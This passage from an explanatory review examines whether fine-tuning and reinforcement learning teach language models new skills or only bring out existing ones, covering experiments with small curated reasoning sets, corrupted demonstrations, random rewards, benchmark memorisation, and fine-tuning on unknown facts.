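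Whether 1,000 examples are enough depends on how hard the test problems are. The model had almost nothing left to gain on medium problems after 1,000 examples, but it kept improving on hard ones until about 5,000 or 10,000. A benchmark of only medium problems would have supported the "less is more" view, while one of only hard problems would have supported Raghavendra and colleagues.

The drop after training on 100 solutions is surprising because twenty were enough in the Nvidia experiment. The most likely explanation is too little training rather than too little data. Sun and colleagues trained on each set for five passes in batches of 32, so 100 solutions gave the model only about 16 updates, whereas Du and colleagues made fifty passes through their twenty solutions. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), cites several studies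 in which repeated passes through the data were important for learning to reason. Part of the rise in the table may therefore come from more updates, and training longer on the small sets might produce a flatter curve.

Training on more data also worked better than the LIMO paper suggests. Ye and colleagues reported that training the same model on a public set of 114,000 solutions gave 50.2% on AIME, below LIMO's 57.1%. Sun and colleagues found that OpenThinker-32B, a released model trained on a set of that size, scored 64.2%, about ten points above LIMO.

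It is also unclear how much careful selection helps. In the s1 paper, training on a thousand randomly chosen examples gave 36.7% on AIME, well below the 50.0% from the selected ones. But Sun and colleagues got 56.0% from a thousand solutions to problems chosen for their similarity to the test and 55.7% from a thousand spread evenly across topics. The length and source of the solutions mattered more. The model needed at least 500 DeepSeek-R1 solutions that weren't short to get about 90% of the medium problems right, and a thousand solutions by Gemini were not enough.

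On the hard problems, the models trained on small sets often took a workable approach but made a mistake at some step. A model that gets each of six steps right 90% of the time, independently, solves the whole problem only 53% of the time. Sun and colleagues split one geometry problem into four steps. The improved s1 model, s1.1, did the first three correctly in nearly every attempt, but it got the last step, and the full problem, right in only 37.5% of attempts. This looks more like unreliable execution than a lack of knowledge, which fits the idea that further examples give the model practice in a skill it already has.

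No amount of this training helped with the four hardest problems. One asks for the probability that a randomly coloured octagon can be rotated so that its blue corners all land where red ones were. The direct method is to count cases by the number of blue corners, but DeepSeek-R1 kept trying a more complicated formula. It succeeded in only 9.4% of its attempts at the four problems, so its solutions were unlikely to teach another model to solve them. A model that could run Python code succeeded in 25%. The failure reflects a limit of imitating DeepSeek-R1 and doesn't show what other training could have achieved.

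By Li and Liu's test, LIMO's 817 examples would count as creating a capability if the model gets eight attempts per problem, because they made many problems newly solvable within that budget. The untrained model found the right answer at least once for a third of the AIME problems, and LIMO did so for about 88%. With a larger budget, the test might give the opposite result.

### Older and weaker models

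Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same 817 examples. This older model has the same size and architecture as the newer one, but its pretraining included less mathematics and code. It scored 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH500, compared with 57.1% and 94.8% for the newer model, so the examples alone do not explain LIMO's scores.

Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining. That is plausible, though the two models also had different post-training before fine-tuning on the 817 examples. The comparison also doesn't show that the newer model already had the skill, because better pretraining might just have helped it learn the skill more quickly.

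A model's size matters as well as its age. In the Nvidia experiment, smaller Qwen2.5 models gained less from the same solutions, and Yu and colleagues report several studies in which weak models struggled to learn from long chains of thought. Some researchers get better results with such models by mixing in shorter solutions or using a smaller model as the teacher. A weak model's failure with LIMO-style data may therefore mean that it lacks the necessary knowledge, or only that the demonstrations are too complex for it to imitate.

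### A high score at a low price

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis doesn't depend on the claim Raghavendra and colleagues tested, that a handful of examples is enough for the maximum score. A model can hold most of what a task requires and still need more examples to reach that score. They therefore include a target score in their own version, which says that, for many difficult tasks, a pretrained model needs only a little added information to reach a high score. They add that a near-perfect score on some tasks may require any amount of information, however large.

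This is a fair reading of the LIMA paper's definition, which doesn't mention maximum scores. Raghavendra and colleagues added the claim about maximum scores when they restated the hypothesis, although the LIMA paper gave some basis for it by reporting that quality stopped improving after 2,000 examples.

The reply holds for much of the evidence. Llama-3-8B reached about three quarters of its full-data mathematics score after training on 1,000 of the 7,500 examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues brought the open model Olmo3-32B to 78.4% on GSM8K with about 150 kilobytes of added information.

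But Vergara-Browne and colleagues could not improve much on 78.4% even with their largest additions, and they accept that reaching the maximum may take considerably more information. Their version of the hypothesis is therefore compatible with fine-tuning that teaches a model whatever separates a good score from the best one. That difference may be what matters when testing whether a model can do something dangerous. Their reply also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because "high" and "little" have no fixed values. On Sun and colleagues' hard problems, a thousand solutions gave 28.4% and ten thousand gave 52.1%. Whether the thousand-solution result supports the hypothesis depends on whether 28.4% counts as high.

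### Examples of very different sizes

Both sides of this dispute measure training sets by the number of examples, which makes the experiments look more comparable than they are, because examples vary widely in length. The sample GSM8K solution that Raghavendra and colleagues print is about a hundred tokens long. Even at 200 tokens each, all 7,500 solutions would total 1.5 million tokens. The thousand examples in s1 total 4.7 million, about six times as many as LIMA's thousand. A thousand one-word labels for a classification task might total only one or two thousand tokens.

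Training sets with the same number of examples can also produce very different scores. Muennighoff and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 rewrite the solutions to their thousand questions, and the resulting model, s1.1, scored 50.0% on the 2025 AIME, up from 26.7% for the original model. In another test, they limited training examples to 4,096 tokens, which cut 74% of them short, and the score on the 2024 AIME fell from 50.0% to 30.0%. The score probably fell partly because most of the examples no longer included the end of the solution.

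Ye and colleagues likewise compared five grades of solution to the same 500 problems, and found that training on the best grade led to an AIME score about 15 points higher than training on the worst. They attribute the difference to the quality of the reasoning. But answer length rose along with quality, from an average of about 230 tokens for models trained on the worst grade to about 5,300 for those trained on the best. Yu and colleagues warn that such confounding is common in the field, where longer solutions also tend to differ in structure, difficulty and the model that wrote them.

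Counting tokens would be an improvement, but long solutions are repetitive, and the model could have predicted much of their text before fine-tuning. A better measure would count only what the model could not already predict, which is why some researchers measure training data in bits.

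## Reasoning demonstrations with wrong answers or corrupted content

Researchers can also test what a model gets from its demonstrations by corrupting part of them and measuring how much of the improvement remains. If solutions with wrong answers help almost as much as correct ones, correctness contributed little to the improvement. Several groups have reported roughly this result for long chains of thought. It is consistent with the idea that such training only elicits a skill, but doesn't prove it.

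That conclusion needs another step, because false demonstrations can still teach a method even though they are a poor source of true facts. A pupil who has never seen long division can learn it from a worked example in which a subtraction mistake leads to the wrong answer.

### The Berkeley experiment

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, the study that made a Qwen model competitive with o1-preview. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct solutions to mathematics problems, all written by QwQ-32B-Preview. Each solution had a long section of reasoning, called a trace, followed by a write-up. The researchers then trained fresh copies of the model on damaged versions of the data.

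To change the content of the steps, the group used the same number of solutions with wrong final answers, replaced digits at random, or removed sentences with phrases such as "wait" and "let me think again". To change the structure, a second model split each trace into steps wherever the reasoning included a self-check or changed direction. The group then shuffled the steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from other solutions, leaving the write-up intact.

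| Training data | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 16.7% | 54.2% |
| Correct solutions | 89.2% | 40.0% | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 88.6% | 30.0% | 63.1% |
| All reflective phrases removed | 86.6% | 33.3% | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits random | 85.6% | 30.0% | 62.0% |
| All digits random | 5.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 81.8% | 23.3% | 56.1% |
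| All steps deleted | 79.2% | 13.3% | 49.5% |
| All steps from other solutions | 77.0% | 10.0% | 44.5% |

The other two tests were AMC 2023, an easier competition, and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems. The paper lists the untrained model's average as 56.7%, but the model's four scores average 54.2%, the figure also given in the paper's discussion of dataset size. With the corrected average, training on shuffled steps left the model slightly above its starting point rather than slightly below.

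The Berkeley group concludes that the structure of the reasoning matters and the content of individual steps hardly does. Its evidence about structure is stronger than its evidence about content. A model trained on solutions with shuffled steps scored 7.4 points lower on MATH500, or 37 problems, than one trained on correct solutions. It wrote longer answers than the model trained on ordered steps, but more than 92% of them began with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", when there was nothing yet to reconsider. Models trained on steps from other solutions would write "Case 2" without a "Case 1".

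The evidence about content is less clear. Wrong answers lowered the average score by 3.2 points, about a quarter of the roughly 12 points gained from correct solutions. But 2.5 of those 3.2 points come from AIME 2024, where the difference is only three problems. The scores also vary in ways that look like noise, since removing 20% of the reflective phrases lowered them more than removing half did. The true loss from wrong answers could be close to zero or well over a quarter of the gain.

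### How false the false solutions were

The model's score in the table collapsed to 2.7% when every digit was random, but the model kept most of its gain when 70% of the digits were random. This is probably because the correct digit is still the best guess at 70% corruption. The original digit is left unchanged 30% of the time and returns by chance in a tenth of the remaining cases, so it appears 37% of the time, while each of the other nine digits appears 7% of the time. A model that fits these data perfectly and writes its most probable digit would still tend to write the correct one. At 100% corruption, all ten digits are equally likely, so training pushes the model to write numbers at random.

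So the 70% result is evidence that a model can find a signal in noise, not that the numbers don't matter. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could already do arithmetic before this fine-tuning, and the random digits trained it to stop, so the collapse doesn't show that correct digits had taught it arithmetic.

A wrong final answer is an even weaker form of corruption, because one mistake near the end can make the answer wrong even when every other step is valid. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found that solutions with wrong answers often contain valid steps. They fine-tuned three small base models on solutions written by people and by a larger model. On competition mathematics, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B reached up to 23% with the model-written solutions. With the human-written ones they reached 17% and 19%, no better than before fine-tuning with four examples in the prompt.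 Gemma-2-2B scored higher even when trained on model-written solutions with wrong answers than when trained on the human-written ones.

Chandra and colleagues attribute this partly to wording. Model-written text is closer to what the student model would write itself, and human solutions became more useful after a language model had paraphrased them. The difference in wording may help explain why the volunteers' solutions failed in the Nvidia experiment.

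Familiar wording is not enough to ensure good results, however. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) compared training on solutions from two strong reasoning models. Solutions from DeepSeek-R1-0528 led to a much lower training loss than those from gpt-oss-120b, but worse results on reasoning benchmarks. The researchers attribute the difference to how the two models reason.

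Correctness mattered much more on a task that the models could barely do. In Countdown, a model must use basic arithmetic to combine three or four given numbers into a target, and the untrained models scored near zero. The three models solved 34% to 38% of the puzzles after training on correct solutions, and 16% to 21% after training on incorrect ones. Even the incorrect solutions could show a model what a legal attempt looks like, because Chandra and colleagues had discarded any that broke the rules of the puzzle.

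The largest comparison so far is *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, October 2026). A small Qwen model attempted 3,000 problems sixteen times each, producing 22,222 correct solutions and 25,778 incorrect ones. Across several Qwen and Llama models, fine-tuning on the incorrect solutions produced 94.7% of the gain in mathematics that fine-tuning on the correct ones did. On tests of science, coding and general reasoning, the average scores for the two sets differed by about a point.

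The models didn't learn the errors in the incorrect set, at least not in any simple way. Qwen3-4B-Base solved about 13% of the training problems before training, 36.4% after training on correct solutions to them, and 34.6% after training on incorrect ones.

The two sets contain different mixes of problems, which weakens the comparison. A problem that the small model usually fails contributes mostly incorrect solutions, so the incorrect set has a larger share of hard problems. If harder problems make better training material, as LIMO and s1 assumed when selecting theirs, this difference could hide some of the harm caused by the errors.

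### Irrelevant traces without a pretrained skill

Tolerance of false content also occurs in models that have no earlier skill to elicit, so it is not a sign of elicitation. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 380 million parameters from random weights to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid.

The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. For each cell it reaches, A* computes *f* = *g* + *h*, where *g* is the number of steps from the start and *h* is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. It always explores the cell with the lowest *f* next. A trace records, in order, each time A* adds a cell to its list of cells to explore or finishes with one. Unlike reasoning in ordinary language, a trace is either valid or invalid, and a program can check which.

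Valmeekam and colleagues trained models on 500,000 mazes in three ways. A model that saw only mazes and correct paths solved 10.0% of new mazes. A model that also saw a correct trace, or record of the search, for each maze solved 79.9%. For the third model, they swapped the traces so that each maze came with one from a different maze. It solved 83.3%, although none of the traces it wrote were valid. With a second, cave-like type of maze, the model with swapped traces solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for the one with correct traces.

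These models learned to solve mazes entirely from the demonstrations, so the demonstrations taught them the skill. Yet the content of the traces affected their performance no more than wrong answers affected Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's. Insensitivity to content therefore can't show that a model already had a skill.

Every demonstration still ended with the correct path for its own maze. But the correct paths alone had taught the first model very little, so the irrelevant traces must have contributed something. Consistency seems to be part of the reason they helped. In a smaller experiment, swapping a few of the traces lowered accuracy, while swapping all of them restored or even improved it.

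This is hard to reconcile with the Berkeley result, where training on steps from other solutions made the model perform worse than before fine-tuning. Valmeekam and colleagues got largely similar maze results when they fine-tuned a pretrained 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, so pretraining doesn't fully explain the difference. The Berkeley group used about a hundredth as many demonstrations and assembled each trace from unrelated pieces, whereas each swapped maze trace was a complete and coherent search. Either difference might matter, but neither group tested them.

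### Longer output as an explanation

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so writing more before the answer lets it do more computation first. This could explain why even irrelevant traces help with mazes, as well as the original gains from long chains of thought. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote an average of 825 tokens per answer before the Berkeley training and 15,902 afterwards.

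But results from the damaged versions of the Berkeley data are evidence against length being the main cause. When the group deleted 67% of the steps from the training traces, the resulting model still wrote nine times as much as the untrained model but scored slightly lower, at 53.5% compared with 54.2%. The models trained on shuffled steps also wrote at great length and gained little.

Two studies tested length more directly. *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026) replaced the intermediate conclusions in its training data with an equal number of blank tokens, which kept length and training computation the same. Length alone did not fully explain the benefit of the original data. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) likewise attributes the benefit to content rather than length. However, it also cites earlier work in which incorrect reasoning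 in a prompt helped if it was long enough, so the evidence is mixed.

Extra length may still be necessary. When the Berkeley group trained the same model on 4,600 short solutions, its MATH500 score fell from 84.8% to 70.4%. But the short solutions came from a public dataset and differed from QwQ's in more than length.

A longer output also does not necessarily mean that the problem needed more computation. Valmeekam and colleagues compared the length of a model's traces with the length of A*'s search. The correlation was 0.40 on the type of maze the model had trained on and 0.02 on an unfamiliar type.

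### Random rewards

Reinforcement learning is a more extreme test because it can work without demonstrations. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program rewards the correct ones, and training makes similar answers more likely. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the program with a coin toss. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, solved 49.4% of MATH500. Random rewards raised its score by 21.4 points, rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1, and correct rewards raised it by 29.1.

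A coin toss contains no information about mathematics, and the model was training on its own answers, so whatever improved its score must have been largely in the model already. This supports elicitation more clearly than any experiment with a teacher's solutions, which always add some outside information.

Shao and colleagues attribute the consistent push that random rewards can give a model to clipping, a feature of the training algorithm that limits how far a token's probability can move in one round of updates. With random rewards, the ordinary pushes up and down cancel out on average, leaving a correction that applies only when a probability has moved past one of its limits.

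Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give an example with limits 20% above and below a token's starting probability. A token that starts at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and corrections from the two sides roughly balance. A token that starts at 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02. Because no probability can exceed 1, the upper correction never applies, and the remaining corrections only raise the token's probability. Random rewards would therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

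For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such tendency was to write Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code. It did this in 65% of its answers before training, and those answers were correct much more often than the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share to as much as 95.6%. Shao and colleagues got much of the improvement without any training by forcing each answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised the score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

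The effect of random rewards also depended on the model. They seldom helped Llama or OLMo models, which lacked the useful habit. However, *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that Llama did benefit from spurious rewards on two kinds of logic puzzle, even though it almost never wrote code, so model family doesn't fully explain the effect. The role of clipping is also disputed. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2026) finds that clipping makes a model more confident, that extra confidence alone doesn't raise its scores, and that spurious rewards can help for other reasons.

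### Memorised benchmarks

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gains from random rewards might come from retrieving answers rather than from reasoning. Wu and colleagues gave the model only the first 60% of each MATH500 problem. It completed the wording exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark newer than both models, neither completed any problem. Qwen had evidently seen many of the MATH500 problems in pretraining.

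Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. Similarly, Shao and colleagues tested models on the 2025 AIME, whose problems are too recent for the models to have memorised. Rewards unrelated to correct answers changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

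Part of the gain on MATH500 may also come from a poor starting score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B does badly with its official chat format, and Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent improvement only raised its score to what the untrained model achieved without that format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a web page on the same project, reports that an irrelevant prompt improved the score by 19.4%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found the same problem in several reinforcement learning papers when they compared the untrained scores with official figures. They argue that training should at least beat a good prompt. By February 2026, Shao and colleagues had revised their abstract to warn that large gains from random rewards may "not reflect genuine capability improvements".

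Memorisation can't explain everything, though. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems and published training snapshots of OLMo-2, an open model. Near the end of the main pretraining stage, correct rewards raised the score by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. The developers then switched to a smaller, curated mix of data. After only 5 billion tokens of it, random rewards raised the score by an average of 26.8 points, from 13.5%.

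This looks like a latent skill that became easy to bring out at a certain point in training. But the result is fragile. Four of the eight runs accounted for most of the 26.8-point average gain. Across twelve snapshots from the later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that 26.8-point gain, and only three snapshots gained more than 10 points on average.

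Mao and colleagues also trained one snapshot on questions made of random tokens. When the prompt kept an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. This suggests that the instruction alone was enough to elicit useful behaviour. The 68.5% is a poor measure of the size of that effect, because picking the best run requires correct answers, which random rewards do not provide.

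Contamination is a concern for the Berkeley experiment too. Wu and colleagues found signs of memorisation in Qwen2.5 models on three of the experiment's four tests (MATH500, AMC and AIME 2024), though they did not test the 32-billion-parameter version. If that model had also memorised some of the answers, its tolerance of false solutions would be less surprising. The later comparison by Yu, Liang and colleagues is less open to this concern because they also found similar results with correct and incorrect solutions on the 2026 AIME.

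### An old skill or a new procedure

The Berkeley study's best evidence for elicitation comes from sampling the models repeatedly before fine-tuning, not from its experiments with corrupted data. The group counted an olympiad problem as solved if any of a model's answers was correct. Fine-tuning on long solutions helped about as much as allowing 2 to 16 attempts. Models that gained little from extra attempts, such as Llama-3.1-8B, also gained little from fine-tuning. By Li and Liu's test, with 16 attempts allowed, most of the improvement would count as elicitation.

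Yu, Liang and colleagues limited what the demonstrations could teach by keeping only problems that the base model already solved in at least seven of eight attempts. This left 444 problems for an 8-billion-parameter model and 643 for a 14-billion-parameter one. Training on these still improved the models' scores on other problems. The solutions can't have added much mathematics that the models lacked for the training problems, so the models must have picked up something more general.

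The Berkeley group also bases an argument on LoRA, which other researchers have found to do poorly on tasks that need new knowledge. After training on 7,000 of QwQ's solutions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 with LoRA and 33.3% with ordinary fine-tuning, a difference of two problems. The group infers that long reasoning depends on learning a pattern rather than deep knowledge. That may be right, but the pattern could still be new to the model. LoRA changed fewer than 5% of the model's parameters, but that could still be hundreds of millions, and learning a method of working might require changing very few.

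Fine-tuning on about 16,000 examples with solutions by DeepSeek-R1 raised the four-test average from 54.2% to 69.4%, and larger sets of up to 64,000 raised it further. Like the rising curves in earlier experiments, these gains could reflect either practice or new learning.

The case that fine-tuning taught the model a procedure rests on how its behaviour changed. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct used almost no reflective phrases in its answers to AIME problems before training, and an average of 261 per answer afterwards. Removing these phrases from the training data did little harm, but the model had not previously shown the habit of trying an approach, checking it and turning back. The order of the steps in the demonstrations and the links between them mattered most, as one would expect if the model was learning how to organise its work. Yu, Liang and colleagues likewise describe the effect as learning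 to arrange existing knowledge into sustained reasoning.

Models tolerate false supervision best where they are already strong. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen models still gained from reinforcement learning in mathematics and science when up to 70% of the reference answers were wrong. Once half the answers were wrong, however, Qwen models did worse on graph problems, and Llama models did worse in mathematics and science. Together with the Countdown results, these findings suggest that errors in the supervision do little harm when a model can already carry out the individual steps, but considerable harm when it can't.

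For Qwen and competition mathematics, fine-tuning most plausibly drew on algebra and arithmetic the model already had and gave it a better procedure for using them. Added computation probably helps, but only when the model uses it coherently. It is an open question whether the procedure was also latent in the model. Repeated sampling shows that the model could reach many of the right answers before fine-tuning, but not that it could reach them by long, self-correcting reasoning. Fine-tuning therefore counts as elicitation if the skill is defined as solving the problems, but there are some grounds to call it teaching if the skill is defined as reasoning in that way.

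## Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Nobody knows exactly what Qwen could do before fine-tuning, so it is hard to say whether fine-tuning taught it to reason at length. Facts are easier to study because a researcher can ask a model for a fact many times before fine-tuning. If the right answer never appears, training on that fact is a fairly clear attempt at teaching. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tried this with thousands of facts in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* The model learned facts it had never produced, but much more slowly than facts it had produced, and its answers to other questions got worse as it learned the new facts.

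### Four grades of knowledge

The task was closed-book question answering, in which a model must answer from its weights alone. The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset of short questions, such as "Where is Paris located?", made from entries in the Wikidata database. Each entry links two things by a relation, such as place of birth, which links a person to a place. Gekhman and colleagues used twelve relations and the base version of PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model.

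To grade a fact, they prompted the model with four solved questions of the same kind, followed by the question about that fact. They did this with ten different sets of solved questions because the choice of examples affected the answer. For each set, they collected one greedy answer, for which the model always picks the most probable next token, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness, for a total of 170 answers per fact.

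| Grade | Condition | Share of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All greedy answers right | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | Some greedy answers right | 25% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | Only sampled answers ever right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | No answer right | 34% | Where is Benedict located? |

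In Li and Liu's terms, an unknown fact lies outside the model's accessible support when the budget is 170 attempts.

The grades can overstate what the model knows because a right answer may be a guess. The model's answers for Scott McGrew's occupation included film director, actor, musician and, correctly, journalist. The number of common occupations is limited, so 160 samples will often include the right one. A place's name often suggests its country, so guessing probably also helps explain why fewer than 5% of questions about a place's country were unknown, compared with more than half of those about a person's birthplace.

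They can also be too strict, because a model might hold a fact that it never states. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in three other models, using questions from the same dataset. They trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal activations whether an answer was right. For 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 samples. This is a weak form of knowledge, since recognising a supplied answer is easier than producing it. But it means that a model's failure to produce a fact, however many times it is sampled, doesn't prove the fact is absent.

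Newer models show a similar gap. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, gave models the Wikipedia text leading up to a fact and checked whether they could supply the fact itself. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 did so for 95–98% of facts, but when they answered ordinary questions without written reasoning, they failed to recall 25–33% of facts. Some of that difference comes from the definitions. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as known only if it passed all four tests in another set, two of which asked the question in reverse.

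In the PaLM experiment, fine-tuning on other facts almost never led the model to state the unknown ones. Whatever the training set, the fine-tuned models answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly. Some of these facts may have left a trace in the weights, but this kind of training did not make the model state them.

### The learning curves

Gekhman and colleagues varied the share of unknown facts in the training set from none to all, while keeping its size at 6,142 questions and the mix of relations the same. No person, place or thing in the training questions or answers appeared in the test. Training could not supply the test answers, so test accuracy measured how well the model used what it already knew.

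They updated all of the model's weights and trained for fifty epochs, or passes through the data. When half the facts were unknown, the model learned most of the known ones in the first few epochs, but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. By the end it answered every training question correctly, so fine-tuning had taught it thousands of facts. This agrees with Raghavendra and colleagues' experiment on recent news.

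When half the facts in the training set were known and half unknown, accuracy on the test questions peaked at 43.0% and then fell to 38.8% by the fiftieth epoch. The larger the share of unknown facts, the lower the accuracy, with drops of up to 14 points.

To test whether long training alone had caused this, the researchers removed the unknown facts from each set and trained again on what was left. After fifty epochs, the models trained only on known facts were barely worse than at their best, while those that had also learned unknown facts were much worse, so the damage came from learning the unknown facts.

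The relation was close to a straight line:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (*K*/*N*) − 8.3 · (*U*/*N*)

Here *K* is the number of known training facts that the model has learned to answer, *U* is the number of unknown ones it has learned, and *N* is 6,142. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in test accuracy. For a training set of half known and half unknown facts, it gives an accuracy of 40.6% when the model has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones, and 36.4% when it has learned them all. Both figures are a little over two points too low, but the predicted fall of about 4.2 points matches the measured one.

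The fit uses scores from every epoch of the same training runs, and *U* can only be large late in training. The fit alone would therefore not separate the effect of unknown facts from the effect of training time, but the comparison with the filtered sets does.

Accuracy also fell on seven relations that were not in the training data, though by less (up to 6 points). For example, learning the location of an unfamiliar town could make the model worse at naming a company's founder. Gekhman and colleagues call these new errors hallucinations because the model could previously answer the questions correctly. Researchers disagree about why this happens.

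Early stopping, which means keeping the version of the model that scores best on a separate set of questions, avoids most of the harm. In this experiment, that version came after five to ten epochs, when models trained with and without the unknown facts scored almost the same. Early stopping works here because it keeps the benefit of elicitation but ends training before the model has learned most of the unknown facts.

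The study tested only PaLM 2-S, but the pattern has since appeared in other models. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts. Within two epochs, the smallest Qwen model correctly answered nearly all the known training questions and 93% of a separate set of highly known ones. Its accuracy on the separate set then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When the researchers updated only the model's attention layers, which move information between tokens, it learned to answer 95% of the known training questions and 1% of the unknown ones.

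That last result comes closest in this work to cleanly separating elicitation from teaching. Using it as a test for skills would be risky, though, because a new procedure might depend on how a model moves information around, in which case training the attention layers alone could teach it.

### Which facts were most useful

If fine-tuning only taught PaLM 2-S the format of a short answer, the choice of training facts shouldn't matter. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by training on facts from one grade at a time. The first two columns give accuracy on the whole test set, and the third gives accuracy on only the highly known test questions.

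| Training facts | At early stopping | After 50 epochs | Highly known questions, after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |
| Natural mix | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% |

Training on the maybe-known facts worked best. Compared with training on highly known facts, it raised accuracy on maybe-known test questions from 60.1% to 69.9%, with almost no loss of accuracy on other questions. A model trained only on facts it always gets right seems to learn less about retrieving the ones it sometimes misses.

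Gekhman and colleagues see this as evidence against the idea that fine-tuning teaches only style or format. Their format was simpler than LIMA's and they had six times as many examples, so the model had ample opportunity to learn the format from any of the sets. The argument is good, but it doesn't contradict the other half of the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, because the extra right answers still came from there.

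At early stopping, a model fine-tuned only on unknown facts still answered 95.6% of the highly known questions correctly. It had picked up how to answer from examples whose facts it had mostly not learned. Training on new facts therefore elicited an existing ability before it taught the model much new knowledge.

Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in *Gradual Learning* that training on maybe-known facts can also improve a model's answers about facts outside the training set. They graded how well two open models knew a large set of facts, trained each model only on its maybe-known ones, and then graded everything again. Weakly known facts were far more likely to move up than unknown ones. In Qwen2-7B, 31% of the weakly known facts and 3% of the unknown ones rose to maybe known or better, compared with 43% and 8% in Llama 3 8B. Repeating the test changes some grades even without training, but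 the researchers attribute a large part of the movement to fine-tuning. Since the models never saw these answers during fine-tuning, they must have retrieved them, worked them out from related facts or guessed better.

### How fast a model learns a medical code

Grades show which facts a model learns first, but not how long each one takes. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2026) measured this learning time for individual facts. It used the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of the signs and symptoms of disease that gives each term a code, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. The codes are arbitrary, so a model can't work one out from the meaning of the term.

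They chose 800 terms, from common to rare, and asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each term's code. Its greedy answer was right for 22 of them, or 2.8%. They then drew 50 random samples per term and counted a fact as latent knowledge if at least one sample was right. They fine-tuned the model with LoRA for 20 epochs, using five wordings of each question, and tested it after every epoch. A fact counted as learned the first time the greedy answer was right. By the end, the model had learned 71.9% of the codes.

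| | Latent before training | Never produced before training |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn | 2.9 epochs | 11.4 epochs |
| Peak share of facts learned per epoch | 21.1% (epoch 2) | 9.7% (epoch 4) |
| Learned by epoch 20 | 98.4% | 69.7% |

The paper's discussion section gives the final figures as 100% and 60%, which are hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. The figures in the table fit the overall 71.9% if about 60 of the 800 facts were latent, and the average learning times imply roughly the same number.

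Lucky guesses are a smaller concern here than with occupations. The ontology has 18,961 terms. If the model had guessed evenly among their codes, 50 attempts at each of 800 terms would have produced about two correct answers. A model that favours a few common codes would do somewhat better, but probably not well enough to account for 60 facts.

The model also learned facts faster when its prior knowledge of them was stronger, with no sharp divide between facts it knew and facts it didn't. Latent facts that it got right in at least 10% of samples took an average of 1.0 epoch to learn, and the other latent facts took 3.4.

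Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi tested whether latent facts were easier to learn simply because they were better known. Their statistical model controlled for how often each term and code appears in biomedical articles and how often curators have used the term to describe a disease. A latent fact was still about 2.7 times as likely as another fact to be learned at any given point in training. This figure is an average, because the ratio changed during training. Curators' use of a term was almost as strong a predictor.

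### Why speed is a poor test for a single fact

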